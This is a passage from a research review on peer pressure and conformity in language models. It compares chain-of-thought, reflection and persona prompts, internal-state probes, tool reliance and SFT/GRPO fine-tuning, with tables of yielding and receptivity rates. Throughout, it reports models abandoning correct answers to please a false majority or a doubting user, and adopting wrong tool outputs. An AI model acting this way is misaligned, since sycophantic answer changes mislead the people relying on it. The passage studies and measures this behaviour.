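The two prompts reduced beneficial revision in different ways. With chain of thought, the model's first-round reasoning stayed in the conversation when it answered again. Sound reasoning gave the model grounds to resist six wrong peers, but faulty reasoning gave it a written argument for its mistake, while the six peers offered only answer letters. When the peers were right, the share of wrong answers the model left unchanged rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. Chain of thought also caused some errors. Among harmful revisions with the mixed panel, the share that ended on an option no peer had chosen rose from 16.3% to 23.3%.

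Some of the loss of receptivity may come from comparing different sets of questions. With chain of thought, the models also reasoned before they saw the peers, so the questions they got wrong alone weren't the same ones they got wrong without it. If reasoning had already fixed the easier mistakes, the remaining ones would have been harder to correct.

Chain of thought can reduce yielding even when the model has no earlier reasoning to defend. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 models seven wrong answers before the models had given any answer of their own. Asking the models to reason cut average yielding from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the influence of group labels. When a wrong majority came from the model's own group and an outsider gave the right answer, yielding dropped from 21.4% to 8.0%. But the majority was always wrong, so the experiment can't show how reasoning affected receptivity.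 Hussain and Nielbo measured both yielding and receptivity, and found that reasoning improved both only on subjects whose answers the models could reliably work out.

Reflection mostly sent models back to their first answer. In the panels without job titles, it undid 47.9% of the harmful revisions and 29.8% of the beneficial ones, so it was only somewhat selective. Qu and colleagues describe it as a partial reset. BenchForm's models had no solo answer in the conversation to go back to, which may be one reason reflection affected them so unevenly.

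The averages don't show which models the prompts changed. Gemma had few harmful revisions to prevent, so most of the improvement must have come from the other three. All four models are small and date from 2024.

As an alternative, Qu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, making the model find specific evidence for and against each answer before it revises, for instance by checking the options one by one. This would at least give the model something to do besides deciding whether to trust the group, although a model that can't solve the question may also be unable to check the options.

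### Does a model that yields lose its premise?

Reflection would be more likely to help if a model that gave in to its peers still held the information it needed for the right answer in its internal state. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this information in four open models.

They first tried to read the model's answer, a multiple-choice letter, from its internal state. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The readout should still have detected the model's own letter, but at the layer they had chosen in advance, it ranked that letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because the method missed a known difference between the model's own answer and its reported one, it couldn't show whether a model that yielded had really changed its mind, so they dropped it.

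Their second method looks for a premise that nobody mentions. A typical question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", the model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to its capital. Ni and Zou call Spain the bridge. The experiment had four steps:

1. Select facts for which the model knows both steps and gives the right final answer.
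2. Have the model answer alone, then show it three peers who all give a wrong answer, such as "Rome".
3. Stop just as the model is about to give its second answer, and convert its internal state at several layers into a ranking of the whole vocabulary.
4. Check whether "Spain" is among the top 100 entries, and compare this with an unrelated country that appears nowhere in the conversation.

For step 3 they compared two tools. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, as though the remaining layers did not exist. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by

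$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

which is the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final state $h_L$. This allows for what the later layers usually do, so it can pick up words that the model is prepared to produce but hasn't yet moved towards its output.

The score is the share of the examined layers in which the bridge made the top 100, minus the same share for the unrelated entity. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and the hypotheses for each model before they collected its test data. These are the results for models that had given in:

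| Model | Gave in | Score, Jacobian lens | Score, logit lens | Score with first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.25 |

In this example, three of the four models still represented Spain while answering "Rome". In Llama the trace was negligible. The last column, which uses the Jacobian lens, comes from a follow-up in which Ni and Zou replaced the model's first answer with "(answer submitted)". All four models then showed the bridge, so they must be able to work it out from the question without rereading their own "Madrid".

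Ni and Zou tested whether the premise could still affect the answer by pushing the model's internal state towards the original bridge. At the best setting, this restored the right answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated bridge. The method did not help Gemma or Llama. They chose the best setting after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat inflated.

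A model can represent a premise without believing it. On average, the models that gave in also represented a bridge behind the peers' answer, such as Italy, so the readout doesn't show that they secretly believed the peers were wrong. The scores also depend on the cut-off. With the top 10 entries instead of the top 100, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.12 and the others zero. A low score is also weak evidence that a model was persuaded, because the bridge almost disappeared from three of the models when a coordinator simply ordered them to state the wrong answer.

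The hidden premise was also no better a guide to the right answer than the stated answer. In free debates among three copies of each model, Ni and Zou took a vote on the answers that the Jacobian lens ranked highest. After the first exchange, this vote was less accurate than a vote on the stated answers for all four models (71% against 76% for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). The readout could help a developer notice when models agree in their stated answers but still differ internally, but it doesn't identify which model is right. Nobody has yet tested whether the models that keep their premise are also the ones that return to their original answer after reflecting.

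The follow-up also provides half of the missing test of commitment. It kept the wrong peers the same and changed only whether the model could see its first answer. Hiding that answer raised the share of questions on which the model gave in from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B, from 39% to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B, and from 25% to 36% for Gemma, but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama. Seeing its first answer can therefore strongly protect a model against a false majority, but this doesn't hold for every model. Ni and Zou used only facts that the models knew, so it remains unknown whether a visible first answer also stops models from accepting corrections, which is the other half of the test.

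Peers who stated a false premise could be more persuasive than peers who gave only a false answer. When peers gave premises, for example that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome, Gemma gave in on 52% of questions, compared with 25% when they gave only the answer. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 49% and 39%. The peers in Qu and colleagues' experiments gave no reasons, so the results may overstate how well chain of thought holds up in a real debate.

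### Models trained to reason at length

Many recent models reason without being prompted to, because their developers trained them to write a long chain of thought before every answer. The 2026 evidence doesn't establish that these models resist a false majority better than others do.

The most direct comparison, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), instead concludes that stronger reasoning amplifies conformity. In its experiment, copies of the same model debated 724 hard general-knowledge questions. Working alone, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode answered 87.2% correctly, compared with 55.6% for the older Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason at length. In groups of five, the correlation between the thinking copies' answers rose from about 0.91 to 0.983 after a round of debate, so the five together were worth about as much as one independent agent. For the older model, the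 correlation fell from about 0.96 to 0.911.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. If each copy is right 87% of the time, a copy that disagrees with the other four is usually wrong, so a group that compares answers sensibly should end up agreeing more. The correlation doesn't show whether copies that changed their answers were correcting mistakes or giving in to the majority. The two models also belong to different generations, so the thinking mode may not explain the difference between them.

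Reasoning models can yield to social pressure. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists social conformity among their failure modes. In its example, Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, but when the user replied that most people disagreed, it reasoned that it might be missing something and changed its answer to Venus. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) also documents reasoning models that gave up correct answers after expressions of doubt or appeals to consensus and authority. As its title suggests, the written reasoning and the final answer can differ, so a model may reason soundly and still not stand by its conclusion. In both studies the pressure came from follow-up messages, not from a panel of peers giving their own answers.

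More capable models seem to resist conforming better in at least some settings. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a model discussed moral questions with three peers. When all three opposed it, the more capable models conformed in 41.5% of cases and the less capable ones in 91.5%. But the study grouped models by general capability, not by whether they were trained to reason, and moral questions have no answer key to show who should have changed their answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six frontier models on their default settings and did not compare more reasoning with less.

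A cleaner experiment would use one model whose thinking mode can be switched on or off, such as Qwen3-8B, and show it the same scripted peers in both modes, once with the peers wrong and once with them right. It would also have to compare only questions that the model, answering alone, gets right in both modes or wrong in both modes. Otherwise, the gain in solo accuracy from thinking would change which questions count towards each rate.

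## What the prompts cost when the majority is right

Most of the experiments so far either tested a handful of models or showed them only wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo tested six prompts on 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), both with unanimously wrong peers and with unanimously right ones. The models have 14 to 70 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2026. The questions come from MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions with no answer options. The peers were four AI assistants that each gave the same answer in one line.

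With no added prompt, the models kept 74.9% of their right answers on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA. Receptivity rose as resistance fell, from 59.6% on MMLU to 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA. The models relied more on their peers where they knew less, which is sensible. Within MMLU, they also yielded less in the subjects they were better at (a correlation of −0.92 across 57 subjects). A model's size did not predict how often it yielded. Models ranged from Yi-1.5-34B, which gave up 1.8% of its right MMLU answers for the peers' wrong one, to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which gave up 83.7%.

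### What each prompt gained and lost

Five of the six prompts require an immediate answer, which on MMLU and GPQA is a single letter. Hussain and Nielbo adapted four of these from earlier work and wrote the fifth, Anchored Reconsideration, themselves. The sixth prompt, Reasoning first, lets the model write out up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) before it answers. These are the average changes in percentage points, with resistance before the slash and receptivity after it:

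| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

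With Reflection on MMLU, the models kept 7.9 more of every 100 right answers when the peers were wrong, but corrected 15.3 fewer of every 100 wrong answers when the peers were right. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. When Hussain and Nielbo resampled the 23 models to estimate uncertainty, the ranges included zero for Devil's Advocate's effect on resistance on all three sets and for both effects of Reasoning first on MMLU.

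The four adapted prompts differ from the originals. Question Distillation originally replaced the list of peers with a one-sentence summary, but here the list stays and an added sentence tells the model to ignore how the assistants framed their answers. Reflection, originally a second message sent after the model had answered, is now one sentence asking the model to reconsider the question before it answers. The persona is a confident, independent expert who does not defer to others just because they agree. Unlike the BenchForm persona, its description does not mention being open to agreeing when the others are right, which may be part of why it reduces receptivity so much. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that versions with several messages might produce a different tradeoff between the two rates.

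For Devil's Advocate, the experiment compares a right and a wrong dissenter against the same majority, which Zhu and colleagues and Soffer and colleagues did not do. When four peers gave the same wrong answer, the models replaced 22.8% of their right MMLU answers with it. When one of the four gave the right answer instead, this fell to 15.3%, and on SimpleQA it fell from 71.0% to 54.9%. But when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, as in Devil's Advocate, average resistance hardly changed, and 14 of the 23 models kept fewer right MMLU answers than with no dissenter. So the dissenter's answer matters, at least for these models, but a developer can't make much use of this, because adding a right dissenter on purpose requires knowing the right answer.

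### The line, and a prompt written to escape it

To compare the prompts, Hussain and Nielbo plot each one as a point, with receptivity on one axis and resistance on the other. They then fit a straight line to the five prompts that require an immediate answer and the result with no added prompt. Refitting it from their averages for MMLU gives

$$R \approx 104.1 - 0.48\,C$$

where $R$ is resistance and $C$ is receptivity, both in percent. Along this line, each point of resistance costs about 2.1 points of receptivity. The cost is about 1.7 points on GPQA and 0.9 on SimpleQA. The lines account for 88%, 80% and 90% of the variation in resistance among the six points. Hussain and Nielbo call the line a frontier and conclude that these prompts can only move a model along it.

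They explain this by saying that a model answering at once has only its own inclination and the peers' answer to go on. An instruction can change how much weight the model gives to each, but right and wrong peers look the same in the prompt, so more distrust makes the model discount both. On GPQA, for example, models with no added prompt kept 41.1% of their right answers against wrong peers and failed to correct 30.0% of their wrong answers when the peers were right. With Reflection, these figures rose to 49.4% and 46.0%, so the models resisted right peers almost as often as wrong ones.

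Hussain and Nielbo wrote the Anchored Reconsideration prompt to avoid this. It tells the model to decide on the merits of the question and to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right and it is wrong. Its wording is close to Hao and colleagues' warning. But on MMLU the prompt lowered receptivity by 10.7 points and raised resistance by 4.9, a slightly worse trade-off than Reflection's.

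The lack of outside information may explain this result, but the prompt also has flaws. It requires a reason for changing an answer but not for keeping one, so it favours the model's own answer. On the multiple-choice sets, the model can't write out a reason because it may reply only with a letter. The prompt also omits the model's earlier answer, so the model can't see what it is supposed to keep.

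Letting the model explain itself might not be enough, though, because models can apparently give equally plausible reasons for harmful and beneficial changes of answer. Hu trained a classifier on the reasons models wrote for changing their answers, and it distinguished the two kinds of change no better than chance (an AUC of 0.46).

### Is there really a single line?

The evidence that prompts trade receptivity for resistance is much stronger than the evidence that they all fall on a single line. When Hussain and Nielbo fitted a line to each model separately, it sloped downwards for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two sets, so the trade-off is not a product of averaging. But a downward slope shows only that resistance tends to rise as receptivity falls. Some prompts could still reduce receptivity more than others for the same gain in resistance.

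The line is based on six averaged points, with one wording per method, and the prompts seem to differ in how much receptivity they lose as resistance rises. On MMLU, Question Distillation lowered receptivity by 1.1 points for each point of resistance it added, compared with 1.9 for Reflection, 2.1 for the persona and 2.2 for Anchored Reconsideration. It also produced higher resistance and higher receptivity (80.0% and 53.8%) than the persona (79.4% and 50.1%) or Anchored Reconsideration (79.8% and 48.9%). On GPQA, the persona beat Anchored Reconsideration on both rates. These results could not occur if every prompt lay exactly on one downward line, because a prompt that was better on one rate would always be worse on the other.

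Question Distillation lies above the fitted line on all three sets, by 1.3 to 1.9 points of resistance, while Anchored Reconsideration and Devil's Advocate lie below it on all three. Reasoning first lies 3.3 points above the line on MMLU, and Hussain and Nielbo treat it as the exception. These differences between prompts are small and come from the same 23 models, so other wordings might change the order. Checking this would require testing several wordings of each method.

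The loss of receptivity also differs between experiments. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, reflection lowered receptivity by only about 0.85 points for each point of resistance it added. Their models were smaller and had their own first answers in context. A developer therefore can't use Hussain and Nielbo's line to predict how much a prompt will lower receptivity with a different model or set-up.

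Some of the receptivity these prompts reduce may have little to do with peers. In Hu and Qu's experiment, six unattributed lines stating the right answer corrected 63.1% of wrong answers, and the same lines attributed to numbered people corrected 55.5%. The drawback for a developer is the same either way, because the model misses the correction.

### When reasoning improves both rates

The "reasoning first" prompt shows the model the same peers but tells it to work through the question step by step before deciding. Hussain and Nielbo split the 57 MMLU subjects into two groups. In 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics, formal logic and accounting, one can usually derive the answer from the question and general principles. The other 37, such as history, law and medicine, depend mainly on recall.

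| Subjects | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 70.7% → 77.9% (+7.2) | 62.9% → 72.5% (+9.6) |
| Recall | 76.3% → 77.1% (+0.9) | 57.9% → 56.7% (−1.3) |

Both gains on the derivable subjects are larger than chance would readily explain, although the range for receptivity is +0.4 to +19.2. Neither change on the recall subjects is distinguishable from zero. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the difference to derivations giving the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. A sound derivation supports the right answer whether the peers are right or wrong. They argue that greater skill at the derivable subjects doesn't explain the gains, since the models' average accuracy was lower there (66.0%) than on the recall subjects (79.2%).

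Hussain and Nielbo split the subjects into derivable and recall after seeing that reasoning helped on MMLU but not on the other two sets, so they could have shaped the split to fit those results. To check it, they gave a rater only the written criterion, and the rater sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, differing only on astronomy. They also divided each list in half by taking alternate subjects. Reasoning helped more on derivable subjects than on recall subjects in both halves, by 5.5 points of resistance and 11.6 of receptivity in one, and by 7.2 and 10.7 in the other.

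These checks show that Hussain and Nielbo applied the criterion consistently and that the result doesn't depend on a few subjects. But both checks reuse the same models and questions, so they can't show that the criterion would hold for others. Hussain and Nielbo say that testing this would require a new group of models or a fourth dataset.

A more serious problem is that the models never got the reasoning prompt when they answered without peers; they answered immediately. The 9.6-point gain in receptivity may therefore come more from better algebra than from better use of peers' answers.

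On GPQA and SimpleQA, prompting the models to reason made them less receptive to correct majorities, as the other prompts did. SimpleQA's questions involve little that can be worked out by reasoning. Answers to GPQA's questions can often be derived, but Hussain and Nielbo argue from the models' low average accuracy that they rarely complete the derivation. However, that average also comes from immediate answers, so it doesn't show how often the models succeed when they have room to reason. It is plausible that reasoning helps where a model can complete the derivation, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

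### Would tools or retrieved evidence do better?

Hussain and Nielbo predict that a tool call or a retrieved document would improve both rates even where reasoning doesn't, because the check would no longer depend on the model's derivation. They did not test this, and related experiments give reasons for caution.

A model can have the evidence and still not use it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave five models the passages or database descriptions they needed, along with a message from another model that had already answered. The models answered correctly from the evidence alone in 2,667 cases. After reading the message, they got 11.1% of these wrong, and as many as 32% for one combination of model and question set. In 77 of the 82 such errors the researchers examined, the model had adopted the message's wrong answer. Telling the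 models to put the evidence first did not reduce these errors. When models wrote out their reasoning, they often cited the right evidence but still followed the message.

The tool itself can also be wrong, and a false search result can mislead a model much as a false majority does. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what three tools returned to 14 models. When search results contained a plausible wrong answer, the models adopted it on 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without a tool. When a code-running tool returned a wrong number, they adopted it on 33.5%. In a smaller search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%.

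However, Yang and colleagues also found that telling models to verify tool results made them adopt fewer wrong results from all three tools, while largely preserving their accuracy when the results were right. This instruction seems to have avoided most of the trade-off, probably because a model with tools can search again or redo a calculation, whereas a model that may reply only with a letter cannot check anything. Researchers could test Hussain and Nielbo's prediction directly by showing the same models right and wrong answers from peers, both with and without a reliable tool.

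### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let $a$ be the number of questions on which only the model is right, and $b$ the number on which only its unanimous peers are right. With Reflection's MMLU figures, the change in the number of right answers is

$$0.079\,a - 0.153\,b$$

This is positive only if $a$ is more than about 1.94 times $b$. In other words, on the questions where exactly one side is right, the model has to be that side at least 66% of the time. The same calculation gives these thresholds for the other prompts that require an immediate answer:

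| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Distillation | 53% | 58% | Unclear |
| Empowered Persona | 68% | 57% | 54% |
| Reflection | 66% | 66% | 44% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 69% | 71% | 52% |

Devil's Advocate is missing because its effect on resistance was indistinguishable from zero. On SimpleQA, both of Question Distillation's effects were too small to give a meaningful threshold.

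Suppose the peers oppose the model on every question and are right whenever it is wrong. Reflection then raises the accuracy of a model that is right on 70% of MMLU questions by about 0.9 points, because $0.7 \times 7.9 - 0.3 \times 15.3 \approx 0.9$. A model that is right on 50% loses about 3.7 points. The losses are larger on the harder sets, where low resistance makes a prompt seem most needed. At the average accuracy of Hussain and Nielbo's models, Reflection would lower accuracy by about 7.0 points on GPQA and 6.3 on SimpleQA.

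Peers may also be right more often than the model. In this invented example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly on its own, and its four peers always agree with one another and are right on 850. The model has the average MMLU rates, keeps its right answer whenever the peers share it, and stays wrong when nobody is right:

| Who is right at first | Questions | Right at the end, no added prompt | Right at the end, Reflection |
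|---|---|---|---|
| Model and peers | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Only the model | 70 | 52 | 58 |
| Only the peers | 220 | 131 | 97 |
| Nobody | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 813 | 785 |

With Reflection, the model keeps six more of its 70 right answers but accepts 34 fewer corrections, so it ends up with 28 fewer right answers. Always adopting the peers' answer would get 850 right.

If the model and its peers are equally accurate, the model alone is right as often as the peers alone are. All the MMLU and GPQA thresholds are above 50%, so at these average rates every prompt in the threshold table would then lower accuracy on those sets. The prompts can raise accuracy there only if the model is more accurate than the group.

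In real groups, a wrong model often has no peer with the right answer. Among the wrong answers that GPT-4o kept when it reconsidered alone, Hao and colleagues found that no peer was right in 49.2% of cases and a majority was right in only 11.3%. When no peer is right, a prompt has no correction to block, so those cases belong in neither $a$ nor $b$. Split groups also need their own measurements, because rates from unanimous peers won't apply to them. In a separate test by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o answered correctly 14.0% of the time when one of four peers was right and 89.2% when three were.

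The same kind of calculation applies to a program that deletes messages it suspects are wrong. Gong and colleagues found that deleting wrong messages raised accuracy by 10.9 points on database queries but by only 1.7 on multi-step questions, while deleting correct messages lowered it by 20.7 and 25.4 points respectively. For the program to break even, at least 66% of the messages it deletes must be wrong on the database queries, and 94% on the multi-step questions.

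Before choosing a prompt, a developer can therefore use questions with known answers to count how often only the model is right and how often only its peers are. At the average MMLU rates, Question Distillation gives the better result if the model is the one that is right in 53% to 77% of these cases, and Reflection does if the share is higher. Below 53%, none of these prompts is likely to help on similar questions.

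## Fine-tuning on questions answered under peer pressure

A prompt can make a model defer to its peers more or less often, but Hussain and Nielbo argue that it can't make the model selective about when to defer. Training has an advantage because the people who build the examples know the correct answers. They can train the model on thousands of questions, with peers who are right on some and wrong on others, and reinforce correct final answers whether the model kept its original answer or changed it.

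### Building the examples

Each example needs a question, scripted answers from peers, and the correct answer as the target. It can also include earlier rounds, which give the model some basis for trusting the peers or not. This is how the ice cube question might look:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Earlier rounds | Four other questions, each with the model's own answer and the peers' answers |
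| Current question | Why an ice cube melts in someone's hand, with the answer options |
| Peers' answers | All three choose the option that cold moves from the ice to the hand |
| Target | Heat moves from the hand to the ice |

Fine-tuning on correct answers can still teach the model the wrong rule. If the peers are wrong in every example, the model can answer every two-option question correctly by choosing the option the peers reject, without reading the question. With four options, ruling out the peers' choice raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. Training strengthens any rule that brings the model's answers closer to the target, so it would probably strengthen this one, and the model would then also reject peers who are right.

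Even if the peers are right in half of the training examples, the model can still gain by copying them. When they all agree on one of four options, their answer is right twice as often as a random guess, so a model that can't solve the question does best by copying it. In effect, the examples teach the model how reliable peers usually are. The share of examples in which the peers are right should therefore be close to how often they will be right in use.

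Song and colleagues built a mixed set of this kind for KAIROS, a benchmark in the form of a quiz that they first posted in August 2025. It has 10,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions from different datasets. The training questions cover mathematics, factual recall, social norms and riddles, among other things. The test questions include code, harder mathematics, common misconceptions and lateral thinking. For each test question, the researchers did the following:

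1. They asked the model the question several times without peers and took its most common answer.
2. They picked a trust level of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and wrote four earlier rounds in which the peers had agreed with the model that often.
3. They had three to six peers support or oppose the model's answer, in one of the ways below.

| What the peers do | If the model was right | If the model was wrong |
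|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeat its right answer | Repeat its wrong answer |
| Oppose-hard | Give the wrong answer it finds most likely | Give a different wrong answer it finds likely |
| Oppose-easy | Give the wrong answer it finds least likely | Give the right answer |

They prepared the training questions in the same way, balancing agreement and disagreement in the earlier rounds. Their pseudocode picks a behaviour for each peer separately, but their results list one behaviour per question, so the peers on a question may all have behaved alike.

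Each behaviour is equally likely, so on questions with several options a peer is right about a third of the time, whether or not the model is right. The trust level records how often the peers agreed with the model rather than how often they were right, and it is unrelated to what they do next. Nothing in these examples would therefore teach a model how to use a peer's track record. By contrast, *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to recognise reliable peers.

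Models do react to these histories before any training, as the results for Qwen2.5-14B show:

| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | Peers never agreed with it before | Peers always agreed with it before |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept, supportive peers | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right answers kept, peers back a likely wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right answers kept, peers back an unlikely wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
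| Wrong answers corrected, peers are right | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Just by having agreed with the model in the past, peers raised its receptivity by about 5 points but lowered its resistance by 13 to 22 points.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model reads the prompt $x$ and predicts the target answer $y$ one token at a time. The training measures the error as

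$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the next correct token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the target. The less likely the model thought the correct token was, the larger the error. After each batch of examples, the training changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Song and colleagues went through their training set once.

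The training targets were template sentences that stated the correct answer without reasoning. When the peers are right, the error is therefore the same whether the model copies them or solves the problem.

### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and a program gives each reply a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

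$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of replies, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a reply if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. In an invented example with four replies to the ice cube question and three wrong peers in the prompt, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

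| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Works out which way heat flows and answers correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| Notes that all three peers agree and follows them | 0 | −0.58 |
| Works out which way heat flows, then defers to the peers | 0 | −0.58 |
| Chooses an option that nobody gave | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the first reply more likely and the other three less likely. If the peers had been right, following them would have earned the reward. If all four replies are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the answer from that question.

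Song and colleagues sampled eight replies per prompt and used each group for four rounds of updates. GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. Unlike the study's SFT targets, the sampled replies contain reasoning, so GRPO can reinforce a way of reaching the answer. But rewarding correct answers can also reinforce a bad habit that often works, such as relying on peers who are usually right. A model with that habit can fail when all its peers are wrong.

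### What training changed in KAIROS

Song and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two prompts based on BenchForm's, one giving the model an independent persona and the other asking it to reflect. The figures below are accuracy percentages averaged over the five models, calculated from the paper's results for each of its nine test datasets. GRPO refers to the version with a plain prompt and a reward for correct answers.

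| Method | Alone | With peers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 51.2 | −3.8 |
| Persona | 59.9 | 52.4 | −7.5 |
| Reflection | 55.0 | 48.2 | −6.8 |
| SFT | 53.3 | 44.3 | −9.0 |
| GRPO, no peers in training | 67.0 | 56.7 | −10.3 |
| GRPO, peers in training | 65.6 | 60.7 | −4.9 |

SFT made the models less accurate, especially with peers present. It lowered resistance by an average of 16.3 points and raised receptivity by 6.6. For a model that answers 55% of questions correctly on its own, the two changes together mean about six fewer right answers per 100. GRPO brought resistance back to within one point of the untrained models' level and kept some of the gain in receptivity. When its training included peers, GRPO also gave the highest accuracy under peer pressure.

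Some of GRPO's advantage may come from its prompt, which tells the model to think before answering, whereas the usual prompt asks only for an answer in a fixed format. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B scored 40.2% when answering alone. The persona prompt by itself raised this to 75.1%, nearly as high as GRPO's 78.1%. A more confident persona can hardly explain such a jump, so the model was probably writing out its working. Song and colleagues report no results for untrained models with GRPO's prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the 10.6-point gain in solo accuracy required training.

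Training also mattered beyond mathematics, however. Across all nine datasets, Qwen2.5-14B scored 71.5% with peers after GRPO and 62.5% with the persona.

### Did GRPO make the models more robust?

Song and colleagues use "robustness" to mean how little a model's accuracy changes when peers are present, compared with its accuracy alone. The 2025 version of their paper is inconsistent about how GRPO affected robustness. GRPO weakened it according to the abstract and conclusion, but preserved it according to the introduction and part of the results.

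One comparison in that version seems to favour GRPO. On average, accuracy fell by 7.26% in the trained models and 7.70% in the untrained ones. But the second figure contains an error. In the summary table, the row for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B actually holds that model's results with the persona prompt, as the detailed tables show. With the correct results, the average fall for the untrained models is about 6.6%, so GRPO comes out slightly worse. The models also differed, as these changes in points show:

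| Change when peers are present | Untrained | SFT | GRPO, peers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.2 | −12.7 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −5.6 | −16.5 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −4.1 | −5.6 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.0 | −7.2 | −6.5 |

After GRPO, only the two larger Qwen models lost less accuracy under peer pressure than before, and differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

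Song and colleagues published a revised version at ICLR 2026, retitled *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*. Its abstract reports that larger models resist peers better and benefit from prompting, while carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and overall performance in smaller models. The new abstract drops the earlier claim that GRPO weakens robustness, but the project's code page, declare-lab's *KAIROS*, still carries the old abstract.

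In the 2025 results, all five models were more accurate after GRPO, both alone and with peers. This clearly supports the claim about performance, but not a general gain in robustness as the paper defines it.

That definition may be unfair to GRPO, though, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose. Suppose a model keeps 75% of its right answers and corrects 22% of its wrong ones when it sees peers' answers. If it gets 55 of 100 questions right alone, it gets about 51 right with peers, a loss of 4. If it gets 66 right alone, it gets about 57 right with peers, a loss of 9, even though it responds to peers' answers in the same way. The GRPO models' accuracy alone rose from about 55% to 66%, and they lost only 4.9 points with peers, so they probably responded to peers' answers somewhat better.

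The improvement was limited. When peers who had always agreed with Qwen2.5-14B backed the most tempting wrong answer, the model kept 57.7% of its right answers after GRPO, up from 54.0% before.

### Did SFT teach the models to copy?

After SFT, the models behaved more like one that simply copies its peers. Such a model would keep all its right answers when its peers supported them and correct all its mistakes when its peers were right, but it would do badly whenever they were wrong. With supportive peers, Qwen2.5-7B kept all of its right answers after SFT, up from 81.0%. When the peers were right, Llama-3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its wrong answers, up from 44.1%. But when the peers backed a tempting wrong answer, SFT models sometimes did worse than models without SFT.

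Better judgement would also have helped against tempting wrong answers, so copying is the more likely explanation. The training examples also made copying worthwhile. When all the peers on a four-option question agree, their answer is right about 33% of the time, while each of the other three is right about 22% of the time on average. The peers' choice may therefore be the best clue a model has if it must answer without working out the problem.

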